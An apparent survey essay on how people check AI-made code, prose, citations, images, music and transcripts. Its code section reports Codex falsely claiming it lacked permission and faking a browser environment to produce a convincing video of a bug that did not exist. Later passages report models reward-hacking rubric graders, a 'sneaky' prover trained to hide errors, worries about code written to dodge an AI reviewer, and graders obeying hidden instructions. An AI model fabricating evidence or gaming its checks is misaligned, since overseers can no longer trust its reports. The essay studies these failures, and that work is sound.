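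Reviewers often noticed the defect even when they approved the patch, so anyone who reads only the verdict misses much of what the review found. Of the 290 reviews that approved a wrong patch, 111 described the defect that made it wrong, and another 64 described part of it. A further 146 reviews described the defect and rejected the patch. In total, 52% of all reviews of wrong patches fully described the defect, but only 29% both described it and rejected the patch.

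Some of those approvals may have been reasonable. Suppose a librarian reports that the software charges a late fee for books returned on the due date, and a patch fixes this for books but leaves the same bug for DVDs. The patch would fail a strict test that includes a DVD, even though the librarian mentioned only books. Shen and colleagues had Opus 5.5 judge whether each issue required the behaviour that the failing test checks. It judged that 32 of the 55 did not and only six clearly did, with most of the rest unclear. Opus at high effort approved one of those six patches. Six is too few to show how well the reviewers handle clear errors, and a person should repeat the classification. Still, the 45% probably overstates how often the reviewers were plainly wrong.

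Reviewers that could run the code didn't always do so. At low effort, Opus ran no tests from the command line in 23 of its 90 reviews. Of the models' 232 rejections, including those of correct patches, 216 showed an input with its output or a command with its result, which a person could check.

Training may also have made Opus worse at catching wrong patches. Given only the text of the issues, Opus could reproduce about two thirds of the lines in the official fixes that didn't appear in the issues, so it had probably seen many of the fixes before. At high effort, it approved 57% of wrong patches when it could recall the whole fix and 31% when it could recall only part. Shen and colleagues suggest that Opus may accept a patch because the patch resembles the fix it remembers, though the issues whose fixes it could recall in full may simply be harder to review.

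### One operator and a healthcare platform

The reviewers described so far could all read code. Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, followed someone without formal training in software who used coding agents to build and run a platform that handles a healthcare practice's scheduling and payroll and helps with note-taking. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and compared the answers with six months of project records.

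One agent wrote the code, and new agents that hadn't seen its conversation reviewed it. Changes then went to staging, a private trial copy of the platform, where the operator tried them before approving the release. This worked well for anything visible on the screen. For example, the operator could check whether an appointment appeared on the calendar without any knowledge of the code.

The operator couldn't see whether a backup was usable or an audit had run to the end. The only evidence of either came from other software, which failed in several ways.

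| What the operator needed to know | Evidence | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a usable backup? | Monitors of the steps in making one | The steps could take place without producing a usable backup |
| Did the audit run? | The audit's reports | It stopped running and reported no failure |
| How many checks passed? | A summary with a pass rate | Checks that returned no result dropped out of the total |
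| Are long jobs healthy? | A monitor that could also repair them | It took legitimate work for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted operations |

A pass rate can hide checks that have stopped running. If two of a system's 20 checks have stopped and the other 18 pass, a report that counts only the results it receives shows 18 out of 18, or 100%. As more checks stop running, fewer remain that could lower the rate.

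In each case, the software checked something easier to measure than what the operator wanted to know. A more direct check of a backup would be to restore it to a separate copy and look for yesterday's appointments. An operator who can't read code could then see whether the backup worked.

The operator learned to distrust passing tests and began deliberately recreating failures to check that the tests caught them. In the library example, the operator would put the old `>=` back into the fee rule and run the tests. If they still passed, they weren't testing the rule. Ferris and Bonilla later compared the project's accumulated checks with established lists of security concerns and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. This doesn't show that the platform was secure. The case also involves only one person, who built both the software and the process for checking it, so it is better evidence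 of how such checks can fail than of how often they do.

### A video of a bug

A badly designed monitor can mislead, and an AI can also produce evidence that only looks like the result of a check. The programmer Dan Luu describes a case from mid-2025 in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. Luu asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to find which change had introduced a bug in a user interface. After several impossible answers, Codex named a plausible change and reported that it had written a test confirming that this change caused the bug.

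Luu asked for a video of the bug in the normal browser test environment. Codex falsely replied that it lacked permission and offered a video made with a browser automation tool instead. The recording looked convincing, with the feature working before the change and failing after it. But something felt wrong, so Luu ran both versions by hand and found that the change had not caused the bug. Codex had built an artificial browser environment that imitated the bug.

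The video appeared to record a process that had never happened. Watching it more carefully might not have helped, because the deception was in the environment that produced it. Luu could expose the deception because the project still had working versions of the program from before and after the change. Someone checking a similar video of a laboratory experiment would have to repeat the experiment.

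Luu still asks agents for such artifacts and considers them necessary whenever a person will review a reported bug. In Luu's own work, requiring a video seems to reduce false reports somewhat, and having agents separately review the video and the code that made it reduces them further, though Luu has not published figures. The fabrication is consistent with these observations, since a reviewer of the code could have seen that the browser environment was artificial.

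### When the code, the tests and the report have one author

A test can miss an error because nobody thought of the right input, as with the book returned after New Year, or because nobody stated the requirement, as with the missing manual page. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, but it too proves only the statement someone wrote down.

Tests can also fail correct code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request may be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one particular change, not every acceptable solution. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their patches, they reclassified eight from wrong to correct, seven of them because the failing test required a detail that the issue never specified, such as the name of a helper function.

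Both problems exist when people write all the code. AI adds the loss of independence that Wang and colleagues described, which can extend to the summary a person reads. If an agent takes "late" to include the due date, it can write a program that charges the fee on that day, a test that expects the fee and a report that everything passes. Because all three share the same mistake, together they provide little more evidence that the code is correct than any one of them alone.

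Using a separate reviewer doesn't fully solve this. In the talk *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, OpenAI's Maja Trębacz (2025) said that the company's AI reviewer checked every pull request in its internal repositories, and that more than 80% of developers' reactions were positive. But the reviewer and the writer were part of the same Codex model. Trębacz warned that a model could learn to write code that avoids the reviewer's objections, and had already seen people begin to rely on the reviewer's approval as a sign that code was safe to deploy. The healthcare platform had a similar weakness because its reviewing agents came from the same model family as the model that wrote the code.

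Giving the reviewer more to inspect helps with some of this. Trębacz reported that access to the whole repository was very important for the reviewer's performance, which suggests that a diff alone leaves out a lot. Checking the reviewer's comments can still take time, and Trębacz once thought a comment on some old code was wrong and took an hour to find out it was right.

### Adding the missing test

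These audits find fault with particular sets of tests, and a set of tests is easy to extend. For example, Shen and colleagues used stricter tests to check 14,446 patches that had passed the original benchmark, and 18.6% failed. A computer could run these tests, whereas having people reread that many patches would take years of work. But the researchers who built the stricter tests had to repair those for 53 of the benchmark's 500 issues because they were too closely tied to one solution.

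Programmers also don't have to think of each input in advance. They can state a rule that should always hold and have a computer test it on random inputs. For the library, one such rule is that a book returned after its due date always incurs a fine. Suppose the computer picks a random due date and a return date one to 30 days later. About 4% of such pairs cross New Year, so 100 of them have roughly a 99% chance of exposing the bug that treats those books as early.

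Luu worked for ten years at Centaur, a processor design company that relied on this kind of testing. Around 1,000 machines ran tests for about 20 designers and 20 test engineers, with most of the machines generating new tests. When a test exposed a bug, the company kept the test and ran it on later versions. Nobody reviewed code by default, and Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year. Luu has since used the approach on many kinds of software and rejects the common objection that it only suits hardware. The approach does require a way to recognise wrong results, which is easier to provide for a processor or a late fee than for an essay.

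AI makes all this easier, but Luu finds that models write poor tests when they work without guidance. A model can build a random tester that finds real bugs within minutes but misses basic cases that a person would have included in a hurried first attempt, so someone has to notice the gaps. Even at Centaur, one or two engineers had the job of sorting through the failures, some of which came from mistakes in the test generator.

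## Trials in prose: tracked edits, source links and rubrics

Prose can't be run on random inputs as code can, but researchers have tried several ways of checking it that are closer to running a test than to reading a diff.

Suppose a librarian drafts a paragraph for the library's board and asks an AI to make it read better. Below, the AI's deletions are struck through and its additions are in bold, like tracked changes in a word processor.

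> The library stopped charging late fees in March. ~~Over the next six months~~ **In the half-year that followed**, borrowers returned 91% of books on time, compared with 88% ~~in the six months before~~ **at similar libraries**. The change cost about $4,000 in lost fees. Because ending the fees made borrowers more punctual, the library should make the change permanent.

The first edit is harmless. The second also looks small, but it turns a comparison over time into a comparison between libraries. The marks show the librarian where to look, but not whether similar libraries have an on-time rate of 88%. The AI didn't change the last sentence, so it is unmarked, but it no longer follows, because borrowers here may have been more punctual than elsewhere before the fees ended. Any error in the draft's original $4,000 figure would also remain unmarked.

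### Flagging new facts

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) introduced InkSync, an early attempt to go beyond tracked changes. Its lead researcher also led the DELEGATE-52 experiment three years later. In InkSync, the AI has to submit each edit as a record containing the old words, the new words and a flag for whether the edit adds information. In the librarian's paragraph, only the second edit should be flagged as adding information. InkSync then shows a warning beside it, and the author can accept the edit, dismiss it or ask for suggested web searches to check it. InkSync also records which passages came from the AI, so that someone else can audit them later.

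Thirty-five people tested this by adapting a sales email for travellers to Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. About half of the chatbot's suggestions were false, because the researchers had told it to add subtle errors. People kept out 23.4% of the false suggestions without the warnings and searches, and 43.5% with them. When a second person also audited the email, the two together stopped or caught 73%. A check took 44 seconds on average.

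The improvement is large in percentage terms, but the average email still had 1.7 false suggestions, down from 2.3. People also seem to have done the task without warnings before doing it with them, so practice or growing suspicion of the chatbot may explain part of the difference.

InkSync's main weakness is that the AI that writes an edit also classifies whether the edit adds information. If it classifies "at similar libraries" as a rewording, no warning appears. The warnings also don't cover how a deletion affects the argument.

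Later editing tools have mostly focused on how people see and control edits. *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025) attached AI comments to exact stretches of text, and writers made more targeted revisions with it than with a chatbot. *TreeWriter* (2026) divides a document into a tree of small pieces, confines each AI edit to one of them and highlights what changed. Participants liked this, and one who was using the ordinary editor for comparison asked whether an external diff tool was allowed. Yet many said they often accepted the AI's suggestions without looking closely, even though the program prompted them to confirm each change.

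### Links from claims to sources

A link to the right table could quickly settle whether the 88% is correct, but only if the source supports the claim and someone looks at it. Recent measurements raise doubts about both conditions.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models research 130 questions on the web and write reports with links. A program matched each sentence to its link and fetched the page, and an AI judge decided whether the page supported the sentence. For the leading commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the claims, depending on the model. So a reader who only checks that a link leads to a relevant page learns very little about whether the claim is right.

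More searching reduced the share of claims that sources supported. When GPT-5.4 could make only two calls to its search tools, sources supported 79% of its claims, compared with 17% when it could make up to 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. Onweller and colleagues suspect that models mix up facts when they have to combine information from many pages.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. If a paragraph had one link at the end, the program applied it to every unlinked sentence before it, including some the link may not have been meant to cover. The judge also counted uncertain cases as failures, and people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions. Other studies give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark, *DeepResearch Bench* (2025), in which the source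 supported between 78% and 94% of claims, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *DeepResearch Bench* also found that the agent with the most useful citations wasn't the most accurate one. All these models are older than the current ones, so the lasting point is that a working link on the right topic is weak evidence that the source supports the claim.

For *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) recorded the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google results page had an AI summary at the top, people rarely looked at its sources, clicking one on about 1% of visits. This is weak evidence about people whose job is to check, because most of these users probably wanted a quick answer and didn't intend to review anything.

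People rarely click source links, even when the task gives them a reason to. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, asked 394 people to write a short essay on a controversial topic using credible and accurate information from a chatbot. The researchers displayed the sources in four ways. People moved the cursor over a source about 25 times on average when the list was always visible, compared with about four or five times when the details were hidden. But the average number of clicks was below one in every version, and most people never opened a source. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, told 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. Click rates stayed below 25% for every system, yet the students were mostly satisfied with the answers.

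Links can affect trust even when nobody opens them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have checked because they were already suspicious. A link can therefore encourage overreliance by making an unchecked answer look checked.

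People look at previews much more often than they click, so showing the relevant passage next to the claim may work better. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) goes further with a tool that breaks both the AI's answer and the source papers into separate claims, matches them, and flags unsupported claims and any points the answer left out. Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used it to edit AI-written text about papers in their general area, and did a similar task with ordinary citations.

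With PaperTrail, participants' trust in the AI fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale. But they kept about as much of the AI's text as before (a similarity score of 0.75, compared with 0.73 with citations). More than half complained about the time limit of around 20 minutes per task, and one said they had depended on the AI more because of it. The study measured how much text people changed, not whether they removed errors, so PaperTrail may have helped them make better edits without making more of them. Still, lower trust seems to have little benefit if people don't have time to act on it.

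*Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of a tool for literature reviews, proposes requiring people to open a source before approving the most consequential steps, although they could still approve a step without reading the source.

### Rubrics

A rubric is a list of things a piece of writing should do, each of which a grader can mark separately. It resembles a set of tests, except that a person or a model has to read the work and decide whether it passes each item. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), as in much of this research, the score is

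R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

where wₖ is the weight of item k, and sₖ is 1 if the work satisfies the item and 0 if it doesn't.

A rubric for the librarian's paragraph might give 5 points for comparing on-time returns before and after the fees ended, 3 for stating the cost and 2 for making a recommendation. The librarian's draft scores 10 out of 10 and the AI's version scores 5, so the bad edit shows up in the score. But if the first item were worded "gives an on-time rate and a figure to compare it with", both versions would get full marks, even if the AI had made up the 88%.

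A good rubric brings AI graders closer to experts. In *iRULER* (2026), two experienced writing tutors graded essays, and their total scores agreed better with a model's when the model used a rubric (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement) than when it didn't (0.76). Agreement on single criteria was lower, between 0.53 and 0.73. Disagreements on single criteria can cancel out in the total, which is a problem for a reviewer who wants to use the rubric to find what is wrong. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that writing a rubric for the particular task improves agreement between automatic and human graders more than anything else does. It also lists known faults of AI graders, including preferring long answers and obeying instructions hidden in the answers.

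*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying the wording of rubrics made AI judges agree more with one another but no more with people, so agreement among AI judges is not a substitute for agreement with people.

Rubrics also give more weight to some qualities than readers might. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examined a study in which three readers scored 24 AI essays and six student essays in Korean out of 100. The AI essays averaged 18 points more, and the readers gave them full marks for spelling in all 72 ratings. Student essays came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed poorly on those criteria.

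More serious problems appear when developers use a rubric to train a model. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions. Another model graded each answer against a rubric, and a panel of three much stronger models then checked the results.

With a weak grader, the model learned to earn points it didn't deserve. Of the medical rubric items that the grader newly counted as satisfied, the whole panel rejected 39% early in training and 65% by the end. A common mistake was to pass an answer that did only one of two things an item required. With a stronger grader, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

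The stronger grader couldn't fix a fault in the rubric. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's on 85.8% of medical questions. When the same panel judged overall quality without the rubric, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers scored about 1.1 points higher for completeness, but 0.9 lower for factual correctness and 2.9 lower for conciseness.

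Mahmoud and colleagues think the balance of the rubrics may explain this. About 90% of the weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded them for being accurate or leaving things out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or waste the reader's time. They didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and their judges were all models. But the result resembles what Wen and colleagues found when they trained models on simple code tests.

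One proposed remedy, *Rubric Dropout*, leaves out a random selection of rubric items at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), tries to repair the rubric before training starts. The second seems better suited to the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found, because leaving items out can't add a penalty that is missing from the rubric.

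### Solutions that a weaker checker can follow

The methods so far add something to a finished text or grade it afterwards. Developers can also train a model to write text that is easier to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this at OpenAI in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using grade-school maths problems, whose solutions are short reasoning in prose and numbers.

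They first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Human checkers, who had 45 seconds per solution, became slower and less accurate.

Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models against each other, in rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
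2. A larger model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns rewards for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the sneaky role it earns them for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.
3. A new verifier trains on solutions from all the earlier rounds, including the sneaky ones, and the cycle repeats.

The aim is a verifier that accepts the helpful prover's correct solutions and rejects every wrong one, however persuasive. Over the training rounds, people also got better and faster at judging the helpful solutions, although the training used the small model rather than people. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell in a pilot study that Kirchner and colleagues say had design flaws. So the method also produces a model that is good at hiding mistakes.

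The prover trained to write readable solutions solved about 60% of the test problems, while a model trained only for correctness solved about 80%. The paper calls this gap a legibility tax. To avoid it, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, divided the work between two models. One solves the problem, and a "translator" rewrites the solution for the checker without changing the answer. In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of problems right and the translated solutions got 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for a prover trained with roughly the earlier method. They suggest that the earlier method might also do better if the prover could reason privately before writing its solution.

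Kim and Lee had no human checkers, so it is still unknown whether people find the translations easier to verify. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that reasoning can be coherent at each step and still leave out something only a strong model could fill in.

The larger obstacle to using this method on ordinary prose is that training needs problems with known answers. The method might work for reports whose claims someone has already checked against sources, but neither experiment tested this.

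### Where readers disagree about what is good

A reviewer can use the library's records to check whether borrowers returned 88% of books on time before March. But no record can settle whether a short story is moving, and readers may disagree about that without any of them being wrong.

In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of people's taste explicit criteria can capture. They collected 2.8 million texts along with real decisions about them, such as which stories readers upvoted and which code changes projects merged. They then trained one model to predict those decisions from written criteria and programmed checks, and another that could also learn directly from the texts.

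For votes on stories in an online writing forum, the first model ranked a favoured story above another one 66.5% of the time, and the second did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria account for

(66.5 − 50) / (79.2 − 50) ≈ 57%

of what the second model could predict. Across code, maths, law and journalism, the share was at least 85%, although some individual tasks fell below that. It was between 61% and 85% for fiction, humour and peer review. These figures describe what people chose and not whether the texts were accurate. The journalism data, for example, include which articles editors put on the homepage.

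The form of the judgement also mattered. When editors or judges had picked the best stories for a list, the written criteria predicted their choices as well as the full model did. *LitBench* (2025) cites research in which expert writers largely agreed when they ranked poetry and prose. So taste in fiction is at least partly shared.

But experts and other readers can want different things. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human writing to AI imitations of well-known authors 82.7% of the time, compared with 44.0% for ordinary readers. One ordinary reader complained about the very long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for them. After the researchers trained the AI further on books, most people in both groups preferred the AI's writing.

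High agreement on a creative-writing benchmark can also be misleading. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) uses only pairs of texts whose scores differed by at least one point and on which at least two of three trained evaluators agreed. This filter is sensible for testing a judge, but it removes many of the cases where people disagree. *Creative Quality Alignment* (2026) argues that a rubric fixes its criteria in advance, whereas a good story may succeed in a way nobody thought to list.

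Persuasive writing is also difficult because the writer and the reader may want different things from it. The librarian wants the board to agree, while the board wants to make a good decision. A paragraph of true, well-sourced statements can still mislead by leaving out the cost.

| Method | Factual report | Fiction | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags on new facts | Yes | Mainly for contradictions with earlier chapters | Yes, for the facts it states |
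| Links to sources | Yes, if someone reads the passage | Seldom, except for real places and events | Yes for the facts, but links may add persuasive force |
| Rubrics | Yes, with items for accuracy as well as coverage | For set requirements, less for what makes a story good | For known omissions and required counterarguments |
| Training for a weaker checker | Possibly, where the right answers are known | No | Not for the overall case |

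He and Liu's experiment gives some reason to worry about source links in persuasive writing. People who saw sources in a sidebar moved further towards agreeing with the claim they were writing about than people who saw no sources, though few opened any. The other three layouts had no clear effect of this kind, so the result needs to be replicated.

Training a model to write for a weaker checker could be harmful when nobody knows the right answer. The training can then reward only how convincing the text is, much like the training for approval that misled people in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

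## Trials in images and sound: editable plans, layers and scores

Tracked changes at least show the librarian which words the AI altered, but pictures don't come with an equivalent. Suppose the librarian asks an image generator for a poster announcing the end of late fees, then asks it to change the evening light to morning light. A pixel comparison might show that the left half of the poster got brighter, but not whether the generator moved the sun, changed the colours or replaced a lamp with a window. If the generator redrew the whole scene, there will be so many differences that the librarian could easily miss a change in the printed opening time from 9:00 to 8:00.

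Sound has the same problem. A digital recording is a list of numbers called samples, often 44,100 for each second. Delaying a song by a thousandth of a second changes nearly all of them, although the song sounds the same. In a finished mix, each sample is also the sum of the separate parts. If the voice contributes 0.3 at some instant and the piano −0.1, the file stores only 0.2, which could also have come from 0.5 and −0.3.

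A checker would rather see the decisions behind the product, such as where the lamp is or which note the piano plays. For pictures, researchers have tried writing these decisions down before the AI draws anything, linking parts of a finished picture to words in the prompt, and rebuilding a flat picture from separate objects.

### A plan made before the picture

Li, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *RECOMPOSER*, describe an image tool that puts an editable plan between the request and the picture. It works in four steps:

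1. The user describes the picture. A planning agent asks about missing details and lists what it will otherwise assume, such as the age of a character.
2. The agent fills in plan elements such as subject, composition, lighting, palette and typography. Each has its own editor, so the user can drag boxes around to change the composition or pick colours from swatches.
3. The user sets how strictly the picture should follow each element, from "none" through "guide" and "strong" to "locked".
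4. The program compiles everything into one long prompt, with colour codes, box coordinates and small preview images, and an image model draws the picture.

The plan is a source artifact, because changing the palette changes the picture. But the plan and the picture are much more loosely connected than a web page and its code. Even "locked" is only an instruction in the prompt, and the image model may not follow it.

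*Agentic Visual Generation* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes systems that only prepare the input for an image generator from those that examine the result to choose the next operation. reComposer's plan only prepares the input, so the user still has to compare the picture with the plan.

Li and colleagues ran the tool without a user on two standard sets of prompts to see whether planning harmed the pictures. On the first set, an automatic measure of how well the picture matched the prompt was practically the same with the plan (0.884) as without it (0.883). On the second, which has 1,000 prompts and is scored by an AI judge, the plan lowered the average score from 60.2 to 56.9 out of 100. Written text was among the main problems. The judge found the text inaccurate in 138 of the 297 planned pictures it checked for this, compared with 81 of the 355 made directly from the prompt.

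One prompt asked for a poster with a title in English and Chinese, but the planned picture left out the Chinese. Placeholder text from the preview images also often ended up in the final picture, so the intermediate artifact itself introduced errors. Li and colleagues regard these results as a lower limit on the tool's performance, because in normal use people would type the important text into the plan themselves.

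Other image tools offer controls whose meaning is harder to read than a plan's. *A Design Space of Visual Interfaces for Generative Image Models* (2026) compares 51 systems by what the user touches, what changes inside the model, and how the first affects the second. Some have sliders that work roughly like this:

w₁ = w₀ + s × Δw

Here w₀ is a set of numbers inside the model, Δw is a fixed direction of change and s is the slider's position. Moving s from 1 to 2 changes the numbers by as much as moving it from 4 to 5, but the first move might barely alter a face while the second makes it look like a different person. Inspecting the slider therefore shows which setting was used but reveals little about the resulting image.

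In the user study of reComposer, eight people who make images at work each brought their own task and tried both reComposer and a chat interface. They felt more in control with reComposer, and made an average of 11.4 edits with it compared with 4.8 in the chat (p < 0.05). More edits could mean more control, but people also edit more when a picture needs more fixing. The study measured control and satisfaction, not whether people detected errors.

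It does include one case of a missed error. A marketing manager wanted a clay style, forgot to mention it in the chat, and got an animated style instead. The wrong style was visible throughout, but the manager kept working on the picture and didn't correct it until the researchers pointed out the mistake. A plan with an entry for style might have helped, since six of the eight participants used reComposer's planner to review and correct the model's assumptions before it drew anything.

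### Links from the picture back to the prompt

Designers often have a language model expand a short request into a long prompt, and then can't tell which words to change when they dislike something in the resulting picture. In *GenTune*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this for designers of game and film scenes.

Suppose a designer asks for a European street in the 1930s. GenTune expands this into a structured prompt and extracts labels from it, such as "Vintage Cars". An image model then draws the street. When the designer clicks on a car, one program finds its outline, and another scores how well each label fits the selected region. GenTune shows the best match and opens the corresponding part of the prompt.

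The designer can now ask for a tram instead. GenTune offers two ways to make the change:

- **Rewriting the prompt.** A language model edits the words about cars, and the image model redraws the whole scene from the same seed, the number that fixes its random starting point. This keeps much of the picture similar. In one trial, the new picture also had overhead wires for the tram, which nobody had requested.
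- **Repainting the region.** The image model fills in only the selected area. GenTune then writes a new prompt to describe the combined result.

The original prompt is a source artifact, though a weak one. The link between the car and its label is a reconstruction, because GenTune infers it by comparing the finished picture with the list and doesn't record which words caused the image model to draw the car. If the model adds a fountain that the prompt never mentioned, GenTune still offers the closest existing label, which will be wrong. After a repaint, the new prompt is also a reconstruction, because it describes a picture it didn't produce. Redrawing from it may erase the repainted part.

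Designers ran into several of these problems. One tried to replace a single blackboard with a painting, but GenTune replaced every blackboard in the room. When another added a straw rope to a Japanese shrine, the gate disappeared from the image. In an image of a laboratory full of bottles and specimens, several labels seemed plausible for the same object.

Twenty designers, 15 professionals and five students, compared GenTune with a similar tool that lacked the links and the guided edits. They rated GenTune higher for helping them understand how the prompt related to the picture (p = 0.003), for control (p = 0.003) and for satisfaction. They also finished four requested edits in an average of 9.2 minutes with GenTune, compared with 12.5 minutes with the other tool. Nine of them had already helped the researchers identify the problems GenTune was meant to solve, which may have made them more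 sympathetic to it.

Before each edit, the designers had to identify the matching part of the prompt. Their accuracy could have measured understanding directly, but the study reports only how easy they found the task. In a further three-day trial, three designers at two studios kept diaries and gave interviews. One finished a job in two hours after expecting it to take eight. Several designers said that GenTune increased their trust in AI tools, but neither study measured how well they detected errors, so there is no way to tell whether the extra trust was deserved.

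### Rebuilding a flat picture

Plans and links both require control over how the picture is made. Someone who receives only the finished file has to work backwards from it, as the system in *DrawAI* does for scientific figures, slides, posters and diagrams.

It first finds regions in the image and reads any text. An agent corrects these findings and writes a plan that says which parts to rebuild as text, shapes or formulas and which to keep as cropped pictures. A second agent writes a program that draws the result. This agent then compares the drawing with the original and revises the program, for up to five rounds.

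The researchers tested the system on 80 images, half of them AI-generated, and scored how closely the result resembled the original and how editable it was. They needed both scores because pasting the whole picture onto a slide would give a perfect likeness with nothing to edit. The two scores can differ a lot. With GPT-5.6 Sol, text scored 95.7 out of 100 for likeness but only 67.0 for editability. A word can look right on screen but be stored as shapes, so nobody can correct a typo in it.

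Removing the step that reads text from the image lowered the editability of text by 21.7 points but its likeness by only 2.9. Someone who compared the two pictures by eye could easily miss this loss of structure.

Rebuilding can also damage the content. Compared with asking an agent to convert the image, the full process raised average editability from 56.4 to 74.0, but formulas, shapes and connecting lines looked slightly less like the originals. This matters for a diagram, where a connector that joins the wrong boxes changes the meaning. The process cost roughly $5 per image with the highest-scoring combination of model and agent software.

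Five experts rated 200 of the rebuilt files from 1 to 5 for quality and usefulness in further editing. The average was 3.27, and about 80% of the ratings were at least 3, meaning a usable starting point. The experts also judged specific properties of the files, such as whether connectors had the right direction, to validate the AI judge used for scoring. This study therefore comes somewhat closer to testing error detection than the other two, but the errors were mistakes in the conversion. Nobody tested whether the rebuilt file helps a person notice errors in the original figure.

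A faithful reconstruction copies the original's mistakes. Suppose an AI-made flowchart of the library's new policy has an arrow from "Returned late" to "Charge fee", although the library has abolished fees. DrawAI should preserve that arrow. It could also list the boxes and the connections between them, so that a person or a program could compare them with the written policy line by line. If the list differs from the policy, somebody must look at the original picture, because the mistake may have come from the reconstruction.

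### Notes, tracks and synthesizer settings

Musicians have several kinds of artifact to choose from, and these differ in what they let someone change.

| Artifact | What a person can change alone | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Note file (MIDI) | The pitch, timing or loudness of one note | What the instrument sounds like |
| Separate tracks | The volume of one instrument, or effects on it | The notes and settings behind each track |
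| AutoSynth program | One note, one filter setting, or the strength of a wobble | Whether the original sound was made this way |

A song's separate voice and piano tracks may be the original recordings that were mixed to make it, or software may have reconstructed them from the finished mix. To reconstruct them, the software has to estimate how much of each audio sample came from each source. The resulting tracks can add up exactly to the song and still be wrong. For example, if the voice contributed 0.3 and the piano −0.1 to a sample of 0.2, the software might split it into 0.5 and −0.3. Errors like this can leave some of the piano audible in the voice track.

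AutoSynth, the system by Wu and colleagues that writes settings for a synthesizer along with the notes, takes a text request in three stages. An ordinary audio generator first makes a short sound from the text. AutoSynth then listens to the sound and writes a program for a software synthesizer called Helm, which plays the final version. The model writes the program in a fixed order:

p(M, P, R | x) = p(M | x) × p(P | M, x) × p(R | M, P, x)

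Here x is the generated sound, M is the notes, P is the synthesizer's settings and R is its modulation routes, which let one part of the synthesizer vary another over time. Under this formula, the model chooses the notes first, then settings that suit them, and finally routes that suit both. A route might make the pitch wobble several times a second. If the wobble is too strong, a musician can lower one number without changing the melody, whereas a waveform has no single number that controls the wobble.

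Because the program is a reconstruction, the final sound can differ from the first, and the program is no use for inspecting a sound that the synthesizer can't make. The size of the difference depends on the kind of sound the user wants. Wu and colleagues measured the distance between sounds and their text descriptions, where lower is better, with a model they hadn't used in training. For descriptions of typical synthesizer sounds, the first sound scored 0.614 and AutoSynth's version 0.638, a small loss. For descriptions of real recordings, which included environmental sounds and speech, the scores were 0.573 and 0.793, a much larger one.

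Ten professionals who knew synthesizers rated the sounds for quality and for how well they matched a recording or description. AutoSynth did best among the program-writing systems when it had to imitate a recording. The ratings covered only the sounds, so they don't show whether people felt more in control or whether the programs helped them find mistakes. The system also handles only short sounds. Its training examples were five-second clips of single notes and chords, and checking a whole song would be a much larger task.

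### Transcripts and recordings

Speech transcription is different because a transcript is supposed to match what somebody said. It can be checked against the original recording, which isn't changed by errors in the transcript.

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper in spring 2023 on 13,140 short interview segments, about 40% of them from people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 1.4% of the segments, Whisper added text that nobody had spoken. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of these additions harmful, for example because they described violence or gave someone a made-up illness.

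They found the additions by transcribing the same audio twice and looking for differences. After one speaker mentioned bread and peanut butter, the first transcript added a large mixing bowl and the second added an egg wash. Finding suspicious passages this way takes little effort, and people then confirmed them. But the method works only if someone has kept the audio, and it misses invented text that is the same in both transcripts.

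The usual measure of accuracy doesn't single out invented text either. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, explain that most audits report only the word error rate:

WER = (S + I + D) / N

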